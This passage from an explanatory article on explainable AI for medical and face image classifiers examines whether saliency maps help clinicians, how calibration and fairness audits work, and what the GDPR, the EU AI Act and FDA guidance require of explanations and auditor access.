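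Kayser and colleagues also found that the usefulness of an explanation depended on how much correct information it contained and on whether its quality matched the correctness of the advice. Suppose that an AI is right in 80% of cases, and that its explanations contain a visible error in 10% of those cases but in 60% of the cases where it is wrong. When a clinician notices an error, the odds that the advice is right become

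$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx 0.67$$

which is a probability of 40%. If there is no visible error, the probability is 90%. The clinician then has a good reason to be more careful in the first situation. But if a text generator makes visible errors equally often in both groups, spotting one leaves the probability at 80%.

A newer model that makes fewer factual errors in its explanations overall may therefore help doctors less if it explains its remaining wrong diagnoses in flawless sentences. To find out, developers would need to measure the quality of explanations separately for right and wrong advice.

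The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a radiology model, acknowledges that such models tend to give fluent answers without showing the basis for them. It presents a separate set of tools that use the model's internal values and gradients to link each answer to regions of the image, and describes these tools as exploratory and not yet validated. A radiologist could use the links to check a sentence against the scan, as Kayser and colleagues' participants may have done with the maps. However, the tools would have the same weaknesses as other attribution methods, and a map that marks a plausible region could make a wrong sentence more convincing.

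### Should hospitals rely on validation instead?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that doctors should not depend on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. A heatmap marks a region of the image but doesn't show what in that region mattered to the prediction. The doctor has to work that out, and people tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues thought that validating a model thoroughly, on patients from more than one place, was a more direct way to establish that it is safe and effective. They still thought explanations could help find a model's faults across many cases.

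The later experiments mostly support them. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians still followed a model when heatmaps showed that it was using the wrong part of the X-ray. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study did not need maps to trust the AI. Their average trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its performance figures, and was 6.6 after they had used it with explanations on 25 scans.

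Validation has to cover more than a model's accuracy on stored pictures. The model that Rainey and colleagues used had passed that kind of test before it failed on hospital X-rays. Jin and colleagues propose four phases, modelled on drug trials:

1. Researchers test the model alone on new data.
2. Clinicians use it on simulated tasks.
3. A randomised trial compares care with and without it in real clinics.
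4. The developer monitors it after release.

Researchers should also test an explanation in the later phases, with a comparison group that receives the same AI advice without the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues found that only four of the 51 studies took place during real or nearly real clinical use, and that researchers had almost never measured effects on patients.

Defenders of explanations object that validation gives an average, whereas a doctor must decide about one patient. A model that is right for 95% of patients may be wrong for this one, perhaps because the patient has a rare disease or the image came from an unusual scanner. Testing the model at another hospital can also miss a shortcut it learned that works at both hospitals. And doctors who must answer for a decision may be unwilling to justify it with an accuracy figure alone, whether or not the law requires them to oversee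 the AI.

The gaps in validation behind these objections are real, but a saliency map fills them only if it helps doctors tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In the experiments with neurosurgeons and geneticists, the maps barely helped them do this. Maps and counterfactuals are still useful for finding shortcuts a model has learned before a hospital adopts it. For decisions about individual patients, explanations that show similar cases or the evidence for and against a diagnosis are more promising, but they need larger trials.

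A certainty figure may offer a compromise between the two positions. It applies to one patient, but validation across many cases gives it meaning. Researchers can collect all the cases in which a program reported 75% certainty and check whether it was right in about 75% of them, then repeat this for particular scanners, diseases and groups of patients. If the reported certainty matches the program's accuracy, a doctor knows something about the risk of acting on the output without knowing how the program produced it.

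The surgeon who asked about drilling beside the carotid artery also needs to weigh the consequences. Let $p$ be the probability that the outline is right, $B$ the benefit of drilling if it is, and $H$ the harm if it is wrong. Drilling is worthwhile on balance only if

$$pB > (1-p)H, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

If the harm from damaging the artery would be 99 times as large as the benefit, $p$ has to exceed 99%, so a certainty of 75% is far too low. The surgeon could then stop and locate the artery with another instrument, such as a Doppler probe. A saliency map doesn't provide $p$ or the ratio of harm to benefit.

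The calculation fails if the program is often wrong when it reports 99% certainty, and a hospital has to keep checking the calibration because it can change with new patients and equipment. Khan and colleagues report that later simulations suggest certainty displays may help surgeons judge when to trust an AI and operate better. Those experiments used video clips and surgical simulators, so we don't yet know whether the displays make operations safer for patients.

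## What do auditors, regulators and affected people need?

Auditors, regulators and patients usually learn of a decision after someone has made it, and depend on what the developer or hospital gives them. Suppose a clinic photographs a woman's mole, a classifier scores it as harmless, and a year later a doctor diagnoses melanoma. A regulator needs evidence that the classifier is safe and detects melanoma about equally well in all groups of patients. An investigator needs a record of this one decision: the photograph as the classifier received it, the model version, the score, the threshold and what the doctor did with the result. The patient needs grounds for a complaint, such as a blurred photograph or a known weakness of the classifier on skin like hers.

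A saliency map contributes little to any of this. One map can't show how often the classifier misses melanoma. The record doesn't need to include a map, because anyone with the photograph and the right version of the model can compute one later. A map that marks the mole gives the patient no grounds to dispute the label, because it could mark the mole whether the label was right or wrong.

### Finding unequal errors without an explanation

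The best-known audit of image classifiers used no explanations. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services that label a face as male or female. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped them by sex and skin tone, and counted the wrong labels in each group. They needed only the labels the services returned. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the services on the same photographs, a little over a year after the first test. The table shows the error rates.

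| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

IBM's program was right about 87.9% of the faces in the first test, but it mislabelled about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and only one of 385 lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies missing from the first audit, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. The three companies in the first audit had improved much more, so publishing error rates probably put pressure on them. But the second test used the same photographs, so it can't show how far the improvement extended to other faces.

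These audits showed that the programs failed one group far more often than another, but not why. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), a team largely from IBM, investigated the cause in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They changed the skin tone in photographs and found that skin tone did not drive the errors. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair. Contrastive explanations, which highlight what separates one label from another, then pointed to differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks. Lip and eye makeup strongly favoured the label "female".

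If that is right, an auditor can predict failures that the original groups would not reveal. Women of any skin tone who wear no makeup might get the wrong label more often, and so might men who wear it. The auditor can test this by collecting such photographs and counting the errors. The skin-lesion audit by DeGrave and colleagues was useful in the same way, because it identified features, such as hair, that a further test could vary. In both cases, the explanation helps auditors choose which groups to test next, but they still have to count the errors to confirm the predicted failures.

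Counting has its own difficulties. Shenkman and colleagues point out that terrorist propaganda is so rare online that a program could label every post "not extreme" and be right at least 99.9% of the time. An auditor therefore has to separate missed cases from false alarms. For a melanoma classifier, one sensible standard is equal opportunity, which requires the same detection rate in groups $a$ and $b$:

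$$P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{melanoma}, a) = P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{melanoma}, b)$$

Another common standard, demographic parity, requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. It is a poor standard for detecting melanoma because the disease is much more common in light-skinned people.

Small groups also make the rates uncertain. Suppose a classifier detects 180 of 200 melanomas on light skin and 12 of 20 on dark skin. The rates are 90% and 60%, but the usual margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is about 4 percentage points for the first and 21 for the second. The true gap could plausibly be from 8 to 52 points. More labelled pictures of dark skin would narrow that range, but explanations of the existing pictures would not.

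### What can people demand under the GDPR?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives some affected people a right to an explanation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

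The leading interpretation of that phrase comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

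The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used, and the agency had to explain the calculation however complex it was. A formula, an algorithm or a full list of steps would not be enough, because none is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that, for a profile like hers, it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

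The words "actually applied" in effect legally require the explanation to be faithful. An agency that reassures a customer that its program used equal weights has not met this requirement if the program worked differently. The Court also gave the explanation a purpose, which is to help people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it.

A company that claims its information is a trade secret must still hand it to the data protection authority or a court, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

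This ruling is awkward to apply to an image classifier. When the data are one photograph, it is obvious which personal data were used. The closest match to the Court's suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the image that would have changed the label. A patient can do little with the information that a darker mole would have been labelled suspicious. But if warmer lighting would have changed the label, she has a reason to ask for a new photograph.

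The word "solely" limits these rights much more. If a radiologist reads the scan and makes the diagnosis, Article 22 does not normally apply. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the same court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it. A patient might use that reasoning against a clinic that nearly always follows its classifier, but the case was about credit. Another rule restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. A hospital that let software alone make a decision from a scan would normally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that permits the decision for reasons of substantial public interest.

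The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. The European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case.

### What has the EU AI Act added so far?

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I), or because it has a use listed in Annex III. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

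The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers instructions for use. These must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could lower it and the foreseeable risks. "When appropriate", they must also describe performance for specific groups. They need to include information that helps explain the output only "where applicable".

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, says that the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article gives interpretation tools as an example of what to take into account, so a provider could offer a saliency map as part of its oversight measures. Given the evidence from clinicians, the provider should not assume that the map protects anyone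 from automation bias.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. The Commission can also limit some of these requirements for products whose own safety law gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the limits apply. These products could include medical devices.

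The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people subject to a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in it and of its main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so it can apply when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a legal opinion that identifies that other law as Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. On that reading, Article 86 mainly helps people whose cases involved too much human judgment for the GDPR's rule to apply.

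Article 86 covers only systems in Annex III, so it does not reach medical devices as such. The list in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated copy of the Act, contains several uses in which a classifier might examine pictures of people:

- identifying people at a distance, for example by their faces
- sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics
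- recognising emotions
- watching students for cheating during tests
- sorting emergency patients by urgency
- deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services.

A program like those in *Gender Shades* would probably count as sorting people by a protected characteristic. A classifier that helps a radiologist diagnose pneumonia is not on the list, but Article 86 might apply if a hospital used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. Software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone, is exempt from the entry on identification.

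It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. An earlier copy of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the July amendment did not postpone it, so it formally applies. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the main duties begin in December 2027, unless the design later changes significantly. Every system in use today was on the market before that date. Read literally, Article 86 therefore binds nobody for now, although a court could read the exemption more narrowly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

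### Does any rule require a saliency map?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has addressed transparency through guidance, which does not bind manufacturers even when final. In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend that manufacturers communicate a device's intended use, development and performance to the people who need the information, and explain its logic when available. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups of patients. It also includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for and how well it works.

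| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The reasons for a solely automated decision, and a way to contest it | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions on accuracy, limits and risks | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and override the system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
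| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | Formally applies, probably without practical effect yet |
| FDA guidance | Information on use, performance and limits | Recommended, not binding |

None of these rules requires a specific explanation method, such as a saliency map. They mostly require information about performance and limits, which a developer gets from testing. A saliency map could be part of the response to a request under the GDPR or Article 86, but without accompanying text it would be hard to defend as clear and intelligible. It would also omit most of what Article 86 requires, because it doesn't show what role the classifier's score played in the decision.

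Compliance was also a rare goal among the people surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues, but that could change when the high-risk duties begin.

### When the audited party supplies the explanation

Both the GDPR and Article 86 leave the explanation of a decision to the organisation behind it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this arrangement cannot settle a dispute. In what they call a cooperative context, everyone wants the same result. A developer checking a classifier for shortcuts has no reason to choose a misleading map, and neither does a company working with dermatologists to improve its classifier. In an adversarial context, the party that explains a decision would lose if the explanation exposed a fault. Their standard example is a bank whose customer suspects discrimination.

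The conflict would matter less if an expert could compare the bank's explanation with a single correct one, but Bordt and colleagues argue that none exists for a complicated model's decisions. The bank chooses the method, its settings, the model and often the data used for comparison. Each choice can change the explanation, and several options are usually reasonable.

They demonstrate this with tables of personal data, not images. Four methods that explained the same prediction of one person's income gave markedly different answers. One attributed much of the prediction to the first of 12 features, while another ranked the ninth highest. On a set of German credit records with 20 features, each person's prediction from a common kind of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. A bank could pick any of these explanations and truthfully tell an applicant to change the features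 it mentions.

The same freedom exists with image classifiers. In the invented vireo score, changing the baseline for integrated gradients reduced the bill's attribution to zero. A company that didn't want to discuss the bill could choose that baseline and still do the calculation correctly.

A simple model shows how quickly the choice adds up. Suppose that a face classifier relies on a headscarf, and that each of $k$ reasonable methods reveals this with probability $r$. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one produces a map without the headscarf is

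$$1 - r^k$$

With $r = 0.8$ and five methods, this is about 67%. Real methods tend to fail on the same pictures, so the true figure would be lower. But the company can look at all five maps and choose which one to publish, without the person who receives it seeing the other four.

Beyond such selective choices, the explaining party can also make explanations deliberately misleading. Bordt and colleagues think this takes no special effort, because ordinary choices already give that party enough freedom to do it.

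An independent examiner could check whether the company's explanations have anything to do with the model, but would at least need to submit cases and see the results. Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can do this no longer needs the explanations, and can look for discrimination by testing the decisions. In the headscarf example, the examiner could photograph the same people with and without a headscarf and compare the labels. They think the explanations are also unnecessary if the company discloses its code and training data. The examiner could then confirm that the explanation method runs as designed, but still couldn't prove that it was the right one to use.

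This argument is stronger for general questions about a model than for one person's case, because a high error rate for a group doesn't show that a particular member received the wrong decision. The company's explanation may also be useful because others can refute it. If a clinic claims that its classifier responded only to the mole, an examiner can edit the background and see whether the score changes. If it does, the false claim is evidence against the clinic. Under the Court's ruling, an explanation that doesn't describe the process "actually applied" is also legally inadequate.

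The people involved in a medical case don't always share the same interests. They do in an example from Bordt and colleagues, where a company works with doctors to detect skin cancer. But once a patient claims compensation for a missed melanoma, the company, the clinic and the patient want different things from the same explanation.

### What each level of access lets an auditor check

If auditors test the system themselves, the outcome depends on what the developer lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Its examples come from many kinds of AI, including language models, so the last column of the table applies the levels to an image classifier.

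| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The output for any picture | Error rates by group; whether adding or removing a tag changes the label |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | Whatever that information allows, such as a faster search for pictures that cause errors |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | Gradient-based maps; what the internal values represent; how the model behaves after further training |
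| White-box | The complete model | The same, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether a hospital or background predicts the label; which faults the developer already knew about |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can prove a fault exists but can't rule out faults, because nobody can try every picture. The results also depend on what the auditor thinks to try. For example, an auditor who never considers headscarves will not photograph people with and without them. A developer who knows the test in advance can also adjust the answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

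An auditor with access to a classifier's internal values can check whether they contain information that could lead it to treat patients differently, such as skin tone. The auditor trains a small program, called a probe, to predict skin tone from those values. If no probe can do it, the classifier probably has no information about skin tone to act on. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about political bias in chatbots. A successful probe is weaker evidence of bias, because the classifier may not use the information the probe found.

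Access to the training data may help an auditor of medical classifiers more than access to the model. Zech and colleagues could explain why their pneumonia classifier failed elsewhere partly because they could compare how common pneumonia was at each hospital. They could do this from a table of labels and sources, without a saliency map. An auditor with only the finished model would have had to guess that the hospital mattered.

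Another paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because black-box tests work for any type of model, reveal less of the developer's proprietary information and show how the system would behave in practice. An explanation does not guarantee these benefits. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, because the minimum access may not be enough for every audit. To measure error rates by group, an auditor needs only a good set of labelled pictures and the ability to submit them to the classifier. An auditor who wants to know what causes the errors, or where the next failure is likely, needs more.

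Casper and colleagues also expect white-box access to produce more accurate explanations, but it does not guarantee them for image classifiers. Integrated gradients, which require white-box access, did only about as well as guessing in tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. White-box access is better used to find images that make the model fail and to test what the model represents than to produce a more detailed heatmap.

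Developers object that wider access could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors could work through an interface that runs their tests on the developer's servers. They could first write the tests on a mock version of the model and data.
- They could work at the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites.
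- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

An interface that reveals too many of a model's internal values may let someone reconstruct the model, and researchers are still working out how to design one that is both flexible and secure. Developers also have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to provide it.

In practice, auditors have usually had much less access. Casper and colleagues report that AI audits had no widely adopted standards as of January 2024, and that, as far as the public knew, external auditors of leading commercial systems had worked with black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. Their findings concern AI in general, and mostly large language models. Access has varied more in the published audits of image classifiers. Buolamwini and Gebru could only submit photographs,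 whereas DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt COVID-19 classifiers to examine them fully. Both were academic projects and may not resemble a paid auditor's work for a client.

An audit report should state the auditor's methods and level of access. A finding of no bias is much stronger from an auditor who had the training data than from one who submitted 500 pictures that the developer had chosen.

### What helps a person contest a decision

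Most affected people can't run an audit, but they can use the results of one and ask someone with legal powers to look further. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work. The amended AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documents they need to fulfil their mandate through the authorities that supervise products. Those documents should eventually include the system's accuracy for specific groups and signed reports of its tests.

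Consider a man whom the police question because a program matched his face to a picture from a shop camera. This is matching, not classification with fixed labels, but he is in the same position as someone who wants to contest a label. Suppose the program searches a million photographs, wrongly matches one in 100,000 and returns every match. Each search then produces about ten false matches. Even if the culprit is in the collection and the program finds him, the chance that a given match is the right person is only

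$$\frac{1}{1 + 10} \approx 9\%$$

before anyone considers other evidence. This figure gives the man a strong argument, and so would a higher error rate for people who look like him. A map that marks the eyes in both pictures gives him nothing to argue with, and might make the match look more convincing.

Once Article 14 applies, two competent people will have to verify such a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law may exempt the police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate, so he might not benefit from it. He would still want to see both pictures, the score, the threshold and the names of any other candidates the police ruled out, or at least how many there were.

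The woman with the missed melanoma needs similar material. A dermatologist who examines the original photograph can judge whether a careful doctor would have seen signs of cancer. The detection rate on skin like hers shows whether the clinic should have relied on the classifier. If she suspects the lighting caused the error, an expert can correct the colours in the photograph and rerun the same version of the model, provided the clinic kept both.
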